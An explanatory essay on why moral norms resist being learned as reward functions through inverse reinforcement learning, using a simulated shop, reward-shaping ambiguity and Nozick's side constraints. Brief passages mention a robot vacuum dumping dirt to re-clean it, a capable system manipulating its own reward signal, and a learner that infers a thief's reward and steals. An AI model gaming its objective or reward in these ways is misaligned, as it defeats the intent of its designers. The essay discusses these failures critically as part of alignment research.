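# Why Moral Norms Resist Being Modeled as Reward Functions Inferred from Conduct

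## What it means to infer a norm from behavior

Machine ethics aims to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. Designers can write moral rules into a machine, or they can let it watch people and infer what they value and which rules they follow. The second approach usually uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would make the observed behavior optimal or nearly so. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Critics hold that moral norms are the wrong kind of thing to infer this way.

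A shopper takes a mug from a shelf, pays for it and leaves. A machine that records the visit has a list of situations and actions, and several explanations fit that list. The shopper may think it wrong to take goods without paying, or may not think so but fear the guard. The shopper may also pay out of habit, or because the shop's only exit is behind the till. The choice among these explanations hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's visit to the same shop, but it matters a good deal if the guard is absent or the machine has to do the shopping itself.

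### Norms, habits and preferences

A moral norm is a standard that requires, forbids or permits kinds of action, and anyone who breaches it is open to criticism. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what robots would need in order to follow human norms, uses a working definition that also covers social norms, under which a norm is an instruction to perform or not perform a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that other members follow it.

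Condition (ii) distinguishes norms from other regularities in behavior. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so the regularity reflects a widespread preference. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. Walking upright is more regular than either, but anatomy explains it. A habit can be as fixed as any rule and still give nobody else grounds for complaint when it lapses. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms because they bear on many actions in many contexts, whereas a norm applies to a type of action in a particular context. In the paper's study, people were asked which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of their answers were specific to the scene.

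This is already a problem for a machine that learns by watching. A camera can count how many people line up, but the demand that they do so becomes visible mainly when somebody objects. According to the paper, a community may also keep demanding something strongly while fewer and fewer people do it.

Philosophers also distinguish deontic categories (required, forbidden, permitted) from evaluative ones (good, bad, better, worse), a distinction that matters throughout the dispute. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, list several differences between them, of which gradability matters most here. One act can be slightly better than another, but an act is either wrong or it isn't. There is also a neutral middle between good and bad, but not between right and wrong.

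Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that reward signals cannot carry deontic meaning, because a reward is a number and therefore comes in degrees. On their analysis, an action can still count as right in a reward-based system, but only indirectly, by belonging to the best overall course of action. Paying for the mug would be required because no other course scores higher.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* treats prohibitions as coming in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and considers a scale on which 0 stands for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed. Degrees of prohibition are compatible, up to a point, with the view that an act either breaks a rule or doesn't, since a community can insist on one rule more strongly than another. The single scale blurs the difference between a norm's type and its strength because it uses one number for both.

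### How inverse reinforcement learning works

IRL needs a formal model of acting over time, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). For the shop, it would have these parts:

- a set of states $S$ (mug on the shelf, mug in hand and unpaid, mug paid for, shopper outside with or without it);
- a set of actions $A$ (pick up, put back, pay, leave);
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
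- a distribution $I(s_0)$ over starting states;
- a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, which gives a number to each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

"Markovian" means that only the current state and action matter, not the earlier history. In an MDP, both the transitions and the reward are Markovian.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k)$. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that a policy produces a given trajectory as

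$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{k-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which is the chance of the starting state multiplied, step by step, by the chance of each action and of its result. The total reward of the trajectory is $R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. IRL takes a Markov decision process without its reward, a set of trajectories from a demonstrator (the person or agent under observation),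 and an assumption about how reward shapes the demonstrator's conduct. It returns a reward function or, in Bayesian versions, a probability distribution over reward functions.

The assumption about conduct carries much of the weight. People make mistakes, and a learner that took every step to be optimal would have to discard any reward function under which a single observed step fell short. Most current methods therefore assume noisy optimality:

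$$P(\tau \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(\tau)\big).$$

Trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely, but none has probability zero. The number $\beta$, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses high-reward trajectories. The choice is almost random when $\beta$ is near zero, and the probability of the best trajectory approaches one as $\beta$ grows. Some methods apply the same formula to single actions, replacing $R(\tau)$ with each action's expected future reward.

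The plain form of the formula suits cases where each action has one certain result. When chance affects the result, the formula must also include the transition probabilities (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Gleave and Toyer warn that, in that case, the older maximum-entropy method behind the formula favors actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. They recommend a variant that conditions each choice only on what the agent could know at the time.

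The formula can be used both to predict conduct from a reward function and to infer a reward function from conduct. Suppose the shopper has only two options, paying for the mug, with a total reward of 2, and slipping out with it, with a total reward of 1. The odds that the shopper pays are about 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and about 20 to 1 when $\beta = 3$. Now suppose the learner considers this reward function and one with the two values swapped equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, each observed payment multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about 2.7, so after five payments the odds are about 148 to 1.

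The learner now assigns a probability close to 1 to one of the two candidates, but both are tables of numbers. Observing more payments would improve its estimate of how much paying is worth compared with not paying. "Theft is forbidden" was not among the possible answers, unless someone had included it in numerical form, for instance as a very large penalty.

### Norms as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, supplies another kind of hypothesis. Its basic parts are propositions such as $p$ and $q$, each true or false at any moment, and the usual signs for "not" ($\neg$) and "if ... then" ($\rightarrow$). Four more operators specify when propositions are true.

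| Operator | Reading | True at a moment when |
|---|---|---|
| $G\,\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds then and at every later moment |
| $F\,\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds then or at some later moment |
| $X\,\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ holds at the following moment |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds then or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before that |

A prohibition takes the form $G\,\neg p$, which means that $p$ is never true. If $p$ stands for "the shopper is outside with unpaid goods", the formula rules out shoplifting. A conditional duty takes the form $G(p \rightarrow F q)$, which means that whenever $p$ holds, $q$ holds then or later. If $p$ is "the shopper picks something up" and $q$ is "the shopper pays for it or puts it back", this is roughly the rule that most shops rely on. It sets no deadline, so a shopper who has carried a mug around for an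 hour has not yet broken the rule. No shop wants the stricter version with $X$ in place of $F$, which would require payment or return at the very next step.

A trajectory either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, which matches the yes-or-no character of deontic categories better than a reward does. But LTL has no operator for "ought". $G\,\neg p$ is true of visits by the honest shopper, the frightened shopper, and someone who never noticed the mugs. The formula describes a regularity, and it works as a norm only when people use it to guide an agent or to fault one. Replacing rewards with formulas therefore does not by itself close the gap between what people do and what they demand of one another.

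### The proposal and the reply

The idea of using IRL to give machines human values drew wide attention through *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a research agenda that served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The paper distinguishes verification (did the builders build the system right?) from validity (did they build the right system?). In its example of a validity failure, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can dump its container and clean up the same dirt again.

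They doubted that anyone could write down human preferences in full for systems that act across many domains. Writing a utility function that covered a whole body of law was far beyond existing methods. Even a literal rendering of the law would be unsatisfactory, because legislators expect humans to interpret the text case by case, using background values that a machine may lack. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a very capable system might learn to manipulate its own reward signal. They then gave one sentence to inverse reinforcement learning, which "may offer a viable approach" by inferring the preferences of a rational or nearly rational actor from that actor's behavior. Their next sentence listed other options, including methods modeled on how humans acquire ethical values.

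That suggestion is modest, and it concerns preferences, which the coffee-line test distinguishes from norms. Russell himself took a bolder position. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realize human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that human behavior is the best source of information about them.

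Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, replied that IRL alone cannot train a moral agent, and that a system has to represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions. They argued this partly on grounds of accountability, because people judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and the alternatives the agent passed over, and expect an agent to be able to explain these. Someone standing in line can say how they learned to do it, what they are waiting for, or how lines work. A system that has only matched its behavior to inferred preferences cannot give such an explanation. Similarity of conduct is also an unreliable guide to shared norms: one person may call a nurse for a patient in pain while another hurries over to hold the patient's hand, and both may be following the same norm.

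The rest of their arguments are technical. A learner that watches thieves learns to steal, which they illustrate with a simulated shop. The learner also cannot choose which situations it observes. Finally, a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some duties that depend on earlier events, as they show with a three-state counterexample.

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid of explicit norms and reward maximization, because they considered hand-written morality intractable on its own. Norms take the form "always, if condition $C$ holds, then such-and-such is obligatory, permitted or forbidden", and the agent maximizes reward only among the courses of action that best satisfy its norms. It could learn the norms from spoken instruction, or from observation by methods that infer a logical rule instead of a reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz later developed algorithms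 that infer such rules from observation.

The reply's claim that "IRL by itself is insufficient" contradicts little in the 2016 text, because Russell and colleagues had not proposed relying on IRL alone. Its complaint about reasons also applies to methods other than IRL. A method that infers a formula from recorded sequences is no better at showing why the shopper paid. However, the formula is a statement that a person can read, dispute and amend.

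Researchers have continued to pursue the reward-based approach. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) model each value as a separate reward function and an agent's value system as a weighted sum of these functions, using IRL to recover the weights. They describe the model as consequentialist. It does not represent norms explicitly, but a norm can enter through its effects, as when an action leads to a different state if someone detects and punishes the breach. A rule against theft would then appear as a risk of punishment, which is how the frightened shopper sees it. To represent the honest shopper, the model would need to include honesty as a separate value.

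The researchers tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario with two values, the learned weights came within 0.002 of the true ones. In a road network of 714 segments with three values (sustainability, comfort and efficiency), the learner had access to each simulated driver's complete policy, which is more than any real observer gets. It reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, except where routes tied, but it didn't recover their weights. For a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the learned ones averaged 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so quite different priorities lead to the same driving. When the researchers compared random pairs of routes, the learned value system matched that driver's true ranking 95% of the time. All the simulated agents maximized a weighted sum, so the tests don't show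 whether people who follow norms do the same.

### Three separate objections

There are three objections to inferring norms through IRL, and answering one does not answer the other two. One is that the same conduct has too many possible explanations. In the road test, several sets of weights could explain the same routes. The problem is worse with the shopper who pays, because fear or habit could explain the payment, as could different norms. More varied observations might rule out some of these explanations.

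Another objection is that a reward function has the wrong form. It scores single steps as better or worse, while a norm forbids some actions and may depend on what happened earlier. Even a learner that found the true reward function would have this problem, so more data would not help, though a different formal language might.

The remaining objection, that evidence is missing, applies to a learner of formulas as much as to a learner of rewards. When people comply with a prohibition, there is usually nothing to observe. The recording of the shopper contains a payment but no event that corresponds to not stealing.

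## Why the same conduct fits many rewards and many norms

ShopWorld, the simulated shop that Arnold and colleagues used to argue against IRL, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent with 50 dollars stands near a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it. It can pick up the trinket, put it down, buy it or leave. The rewards come when it leaves: 60 for having the trinket, minus 30 if it paid, and minus 100 if it is caught stealing. Each step inside also subtracts 0.1, which is small enough to ignore.

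Let $p$ be the probability that the shop catches a thief. Buying nets $60 - 30 = 30$. Stealing nets $60 - 100p$ on average, because in this model a thief gets the value of the trinket even if caught. An agent that cares only about these payoffs therefore steals when $p$ is below 0.3 and buys when it is above 0.3.

In a shop where $p = 0.5$, an honest agent, one that would not steal at any $p$, picks up the trinket, pays and leaves. The calculating agent does the same, since stealing would net it only 10. If both always take their best option, their recordings are identical however long the learner watches. Under the noisy model of choice, the calculating agent would occasionally steal, but with $\beta = 1$ (and rewards in dollars) only about once for every 485 million purchases.

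If the risk or the punishment is low enough, or the trinket too expensive, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon learns that stealing is optimal, and an IRL system that observes it learns to steal too. Arnold and colleagues grant that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem. They object to IRL in particular because its opacity makes the damage hard to repair by other means, such as talking to the system.

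A learner that watches honest agents at $p = 0.5$ could infer the calculating agent's reward function, which fits their conduct, and then steal in a shop where $p = 0.1$ and stealing nets 50. Removing thieves from the training data would not prevent this, because the agents it watched never stole.

### Reward functions that fit the same behavior

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell acknowledged the ambiguity in the paper that introduced IRL. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) call a reward function that always returns zero the most trivial case. Every policy is optimal under that function, so it fits buying, stealing and wandering around the shop equally well.

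The zero reward function is also the easiest to exclude. Under noisy optimality, an agent with nothing to gain chooses at random, so a long run of purchases is strong evidence against this function, though it does not rule out other alternatives.

The best known come from potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, with zero for final states, and change the reward to

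$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step now adds a bonus for the state the agent enters and subtracts one for the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The agent's actions can't affect that term, so its choices stay the same.

In ShopWorld, let $p = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, $\gamma = 1$. Let $\Phi$ be 200 while the agent holds an unpaid trinket and 0 otherwise.

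| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the trinket | 0 | 200 |
| Put it down again | 0 | −200 |
| Pay | 0 | −200 |
| Leave with the trinket, paid | 30 | 30 |
| Leave with the trinket, unpaid (average) | 50 | −150 |
| **Whole visit, buying** | 30 | 30 |
| **Whole visit, stealing** | 50 | 50 |

An agent with either reward function steals. But the shaped column includes a penalty of 150 for walking out with unpaid goods, which someone looking for evidence of a moral norm might well mistake for a prohibition on theft.

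More data would not show which column is right. In each state, the probabilities of the available actions add up to one, so if there are four actions, behavior provides only three independent numbers, while the reward function has four unknown values. This leaves one number per state undetermined, and $\Phi$ can set it to any value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the corresponding theorem that, without further assumptions, rewards for state-action pairs are identifiable only up to such a shaping term, however rich the data.

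Rawat and Rust (2026) give an extreme example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with the methods economists use for the same task. They define the reward for each observed action as the logarithm of its probability. Suppose that shoppers holding a trinket pay for it 95% of the time, put it back 4% of the time and steal it 1% of the time. The rewards are then about −0.05, −3.2 and −4.6. They fit the behavior perfectly because they are the same probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

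### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proposed this test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and to apply it they worked out exactly which reward functions fit the data.

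With unlimited data from noisily rational demonstrators, two reward functions fit equally well if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which is any change to the rewards for an action's possible results that leaves the action's average reward the same. In ShopWorld with $p = 0.1$, a thief who gets 60 from a clean escape, nine times out of ten, and −40 from an arrest averages 50. So does a thief who gets 50 either way, and one who gets nothing from a clean escape and 500 from an arrest. All three steal at the same rate, although only the first prefers to avoid arrest.

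As long as the environment stays the same, this ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and Abate show that if demonstrators really are noisily rational in the way the method assumes, the learned reward function ranks every policy exactly as the true one does. If the method instead assumes strictly optimal demonstrators, it can recover the best policies but generally not the ranking of the others. Someone who wants to know which of two wrongs people consider worse needs that ranking.

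The guarantee can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the shop hires a guard and $p$ rises to 0.5. Stealing now averages 10 under the true reward, so the thief starts buying. But it still averages 50 under the flat reward and averages 250 under the one that rewards arrest, so a learner that had inferred either would keep stealing. Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee holds if the transition probabilities differ in even one state. Changing the discount factor also removes the guarantee wherever actions affect what happens next.

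When rewards and penalties are large enough, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of getting caught can change what an agent does. For example, a reward of 1,050 for escaping and −8,950 for getting caught also averages 50 at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.11$ its average is −50, so an agent with this reward would buy, while under the true reward, stealing still beats buying by 49 to 30.

This is a worst case, and a sensible learner would probably avoid such extreme numbers. It also depends on letting the reward vary with an action's result. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution is no longer possible if the reward depends only on the state and the action. But if ShopWorld had to assign a single number to walking out with an unpaid trinket, a learner would set it at 50, which already includes the old risk of arrest, and so would get the guarded shop wrong.

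### Wants and rationality

So far the learner has known how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when it doesn't. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ (not the probability above) is a "planner" that turns the reward function into a policy, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They make the learner's task easier by assuming that it knows $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, so further observation would teach it nothing.

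Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and read his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

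A machine that acts on its guess about a person's reward function can incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible for any policy under any reward function. Observing the person's conduct doesn't rule out any reward function, so this one might be the person's own.

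A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, which is how people usually escape from theorems of this kind. The planner that ignores its input does look like a cheat. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together, and on that measure the cheats do very well. They give three:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, paired with the zero reward;
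- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that same reward.

Each of these pairs consists of a program for the policy plus a few extra lines. Any pair that generates the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than these.

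Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account of conduct from an absurd one. One account of a shopper who pays for everything is that she wants to be honest and acts accordingly. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner minimize it instead of maximizing it, gives a shopper who wants to steal and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. The second account is almost as simple as the first, since the two programs differ by only a couple of minus signs, and the recording of her conduct contains no evidence against it.

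These results hold for programming languages in which steps such as "take the maximum" or "change the sign" are short. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible account is the shortest, but they would have to know beforehand which account that is. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would endorse is considerably longer than the cheats. They argue that it would have to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The case against simplicity hardly depends on this conjecture, since the learner already can't choose between accounts that are equally simple.

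### The same trouble with rules

A learner that looks for rules has much the same problem. Suppose every recorded shopper picks something up, pays and leaves. The recordings satisfy "never be outside with unpaid goods". They also satisfy "whoever picks something up must buy it" and "never leave empty-handed", although shoppers are allowed to put a mug back on the shelf or leave without buying anything. A formula that is true of every possible sequence of events fits too, but like the zero reward, it rules nothing out. At the other extreme, a formula that permits only the recorded visits would forbid the next customer from taking a different route to the till.

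Conversely, different acts can satisfy the same rule, as calling a nurse and holding the patient's hand do in Arnold and colleagues' example. Someone who looked only at the movements would see contradictory behavior. A reward learner that pooled the two acts would correctly infer that they are worth about the same, but it could not guide a visitor who is on the phone with the patient and can do neither.

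A designer can add a feature to the state description, such as "someone is attending to the patient". Both acts then lead to a state with that feature, and a learner may well find that people value it. But the designer has supplied the moral concept, and the learner only has to estimate how much they value it.

### What people do, why, and whether they should

Arnold and colleagues also object that even if a learner observed the right behavior in every state, "it might know what to do, but not why to do it". A shopper who pays out of respect for property will also return a wallet that nobody saw fall, while one who pays out of fear may keep it.

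Even if the learner correctly inferred both what people want and why they act, whether a machine ought to act the same way would be a separate question. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make this objection in *Taking Principles Seriously*, using a modest version of the principle that one cannot derive "ought" from "is": no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied in kind until Microsoft shut it down, although the fact that people write such messages does not imply that anyone should.

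Kim and colleagues consider adding the premise that machines ought to have human values no matter what. They accept that this closes the logical gap, but ask what facts could justify this new premise that machines should imitate people perfectly.

That reply is only partly convincing. A designer could defend the premise on moral grounds, arguing that a machine working among people should respect the standards those people demand of one another. But then the "ought" comes from the designer's argument, which gives no support for copying shoplifters. So a proposal to learn ethics by IRL can be valid, but it depends on a moral premise that the observed behavior cannot supply, and the plausible versions of that premise are narrower than "do as people do".

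Kim and colleagues argue that it would be hard to observe only good people, because prejudice and self-serving bias often operate unconsciously and people may not know that they are bad examples. Training on professional ethicists would not be safe either, since their judgments about cases have proved as vulnerable to irrelevant factors as anyone else's. Choosing the demonstrators also requires a moral standard, so the procedure is circular if the system was supposed to learn that standard from them.

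They concede that learning from behavior need not involve the fallacy, provided that ethical principles validate what the system learns. In their own approach, designers state principles in formal logic and derive from them a test for each plan of action. They use machine learning only to judge whether the plan in fact meets the test, so none of the norms come from observation.

This objection is easy to confuse with Armstrong and Mindermann's, partly because they also cite Hume and describe the human reward function as what "ought to be". What a thief wants is a fact about the thief, however hard it is to discover. A learner could overcome every obstacle in their paper and recover the thief's reward function exactly without getting any closer to a reason for stealing. Similarly, a system that only reports which norms a community enforces makes a factual claim and commits no fallacy. The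 step from "is" to "ought" comes when someone uses the report to decide what the machine should do.

### Watching people in many environments

Defenders of IRL can reply that the ambiguity comes from watching people in only one setting. In ShopWorld this is clearly right up to a point, because when $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the calculating agent starts to steal while the honest one keeps paying. Rawat and Rust credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing more generally that a learner can identify the reward function up to a constant if it observes the agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

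One difficulty is getting the data, since someone has to find or stage the lax shop. The settings most informative about people's morals are those where they could do wrong and get away with it, and these also have the fewest cameras.

The deeper difficulty is that the result assumes we already know how the person chooses. Suppose a shopper still pays when $p$ is really 0.1. Perhaps they have an aversion to stealing worth more than 20 dollars, enough to make theft worth less to them than buying. Or perhaps they have no such aversion but suspect hidden cameras and believe that $p$ is above 0.3. They may suspect cameras in every shop they visit. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out relevant circumstances, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and the constraints they face. A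 model that leaves out the shopper's belief about cameras could therefore represent it as a dislike of theft.

For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing more environments does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. They admit that, in real life, one could learn what Alice wants by watching her play hands in which she knows Bob's cards. But that inference already assumes a lot about how people act on what they know. Comparing many people with different aims can help isolate what they have in common, but that could as easily be a mistake as a norm.

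### Assuming how people choose

If behavior cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are, a researcher can assume one and infer the other. Economists do this routinely. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer the rewards. They also fix the reward of one action in each state. In a study of serialized fiction, for instance, the researchers set the value of quitting the series at zero, which let them infer how much people valued reading the next episode.

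Under this approach, if shoppers know the risk and act on it, the shopper who pays at $p = 0.1$ must have an aversion to stealing worth more than 20. It still wouldn't be clear whether the aversion is moral, since fondness for the shopkeeper or a dread of making a scene would give the same number. But the learner could at least rule out that the shopper is merely calculating.

Everything then depends on the assumptions, which the data can't confirm. Rawat and Rust caution that if the fixed reward is wrong, the other estimates will be wrong as well, even though the model fits the behavior perfectly. Skalse and Abate examined how wrong an assumption about rationality can be before the inferences fail:

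- If the learner assumes strict optimality, it tolerates no error at all.
- If it assumes noisy rationality and needs the full ranking of policies, it can be wrong about the amount of noise (the $\beta$ of the formula) and about nothing else.
- If it assumes that each action's probability grows with its expected future reward, and needs only the best policy, it tolerates any demonstrator who tries every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

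The last condition is fairly lenient, and many everyday skills may meet it. Moral conduct is a harder case because people give in to temptation repeatedly and predictably. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to what is immediate, whereas standard IRL assumes a constant discount rate. Standard IRL would therefore model a shopper who steals on impulse and regrets it every time as someone who approves of stealing. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study which found that more realistic models of human choice reduce these errors, but they doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model.

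Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about this reply than their theorem might suggest. People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, their agreement must rest on shared assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose looking for a minimal set that would make it possible to infer the rest from data. The assumptions concern what counts as wanting something and pursuing it reasonably, so even a complete set would not determine whether theft is wrong.

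### Settling for a reward that predicts well

The remaining reply is to stop looking for the true reward function. If a learned one predicts what people do, it may not matter whether it resembles anything in their heads. Skalse and Abate accept this when the purpose is imitation, and some recent work openly takes this approach. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies agents that respond to one another, looks for a reward that approximately preserves the agents' strategic behavior instead of trying to recover the exact one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model of behavior is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

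Inferring reward functions from conduct has worked well in practice. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also cite field experiments in which models fitted to a control group correctly predicted how a treatment group would change its behavior. So the worst cases in the theorems do not always occur, and a reward function inferred under roughly correct assumptions can carry over to new conditions.

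A good fit to past conduct does not show whether an inferred reward will still work in new conditions. In one simulation that Rawat and Rust describe, a four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations, using a method whose implied reward was tied to the training conditions. It failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A method that separated the reward from the robot's mechanics let it develop a crawl. The proof behind the second method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that rewards depend only on the state. The assumption about rewards fits morality poorly unless the designer includes history in the state, because how someone came to have a trinket can matter as well as whether they have it.

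In ShopWorld, the honest agent's reward and the calculating agent's reward both predict every purchase at $p = 0.5$, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Yet a machine's conduct in an unguarded shop depends on which one it has. At $p = 0.1$, calculating agents do steal, and the better the learned reward predicts their thefts, the more reliably a machine that maximizes it will steal.

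## Limits on action versus quantities to maximize

Even a learner that found the right explanation of people's conduct would have to express it as a reward function. Many moral philosophers think some norms don't have that form, because they limit what a person may do in pursuit of a goal and are not part of the goal.

### Side constraints

The usual vocabulary for this view comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick starts from the familiar complaint that utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximize total happiness, would justify punishing an innocent man to save a neighborhood from a vengeful mob. Changing the goal to minimizing rights violations, weighted by seriousness, would not solve this problem. Nozick calls the revised theory a "utilitarianism of rights", and it would justify the same punishment, because the mob would violate the rights of everyone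 it killed or burned out, while punishing the innocent man violates only his.

Nozick's alternative is to treat rights as side constraints on action. Let $A$ be the acts available to someone, $C$ the acts among them that violate a right, $G(a)$ how well an act serves the person's goal, and $V(a)$ the weighted number of violations, by anyone, that would follow from it. The two views are then

$$\text{side constraints: } \max_{a \in A,\; a \notin C} G(a) \qquad\quad \text{utilitarianism of rights: } \min_{a \in A} V(a).$$

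Under side constraints, punishing the innocent man is in $C$, so the number of violations it would prevent does not affect whether it is permitted. Nozick adds that morality need not include a goal, and that people may be free to do as they like within the constraints.

A machine with a reward of −1 for every violation it can foresee, whoever commits it, would follow the utilitarianism of rights. To avoid this, a designer might penalize only the machine's own violations. That protects the innocent man, but the machine can still commit one violation to avoid committing more later. Suppose it has promised one delivery today and two tomorrow, and its battery will fail tonight unless it spends today at the repair shop. A machine that minimizes the number of promises it breaks goes to the shop, because breaking today's promise lets it keep tomorrow's two. A machine under a side constraint against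 breaking promises makes today's delivery. Many people would favor going to the shop, which suggests that promise-keeping is a poor candidate for a side constraint. Fewer would favor killing one person now to avoid killing two later.

### The charge of paradox

The usual objection to side constraints is that they seem irrational. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, considers restrictions that a person may not violate even when doing so would minimize total violations of the same restriction and make no other moral difference. If violations are so objectionable, how can it be wrong to do what leads to the fewest? Scheffler traces the puzzle to what he calls maximizing rationality, the idea that it is rational, other things equal, to choose the option that is certain to best achieve a desirable goal. People reason this way all the time, so the puzzle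 troubles even those who have never accepted utilitarianism.

Nozick replies that constraints reflect the fact that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid more later, and gets both the pain and the benefit. When one person suffers for the sake of five, nobody gets both, and there is no larger being for whom the trade is worthwhile. A rule to minimize the use of people as mere means would still require using some of them when that prevented more such use.

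The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that the paradox depends on two assumptions that Nozick rejects: that an act is wrong because its results are bad, and that this badness adds up across people. It also finds a gap in his argument. If gains to some people cannot outweigh losses to others, it follows that nobody has to sacrifice themselves for the general good, but not that imposing the sacrifice wrongs the victim. The article finds Nozick's material for this further step suggestive but not compelling.

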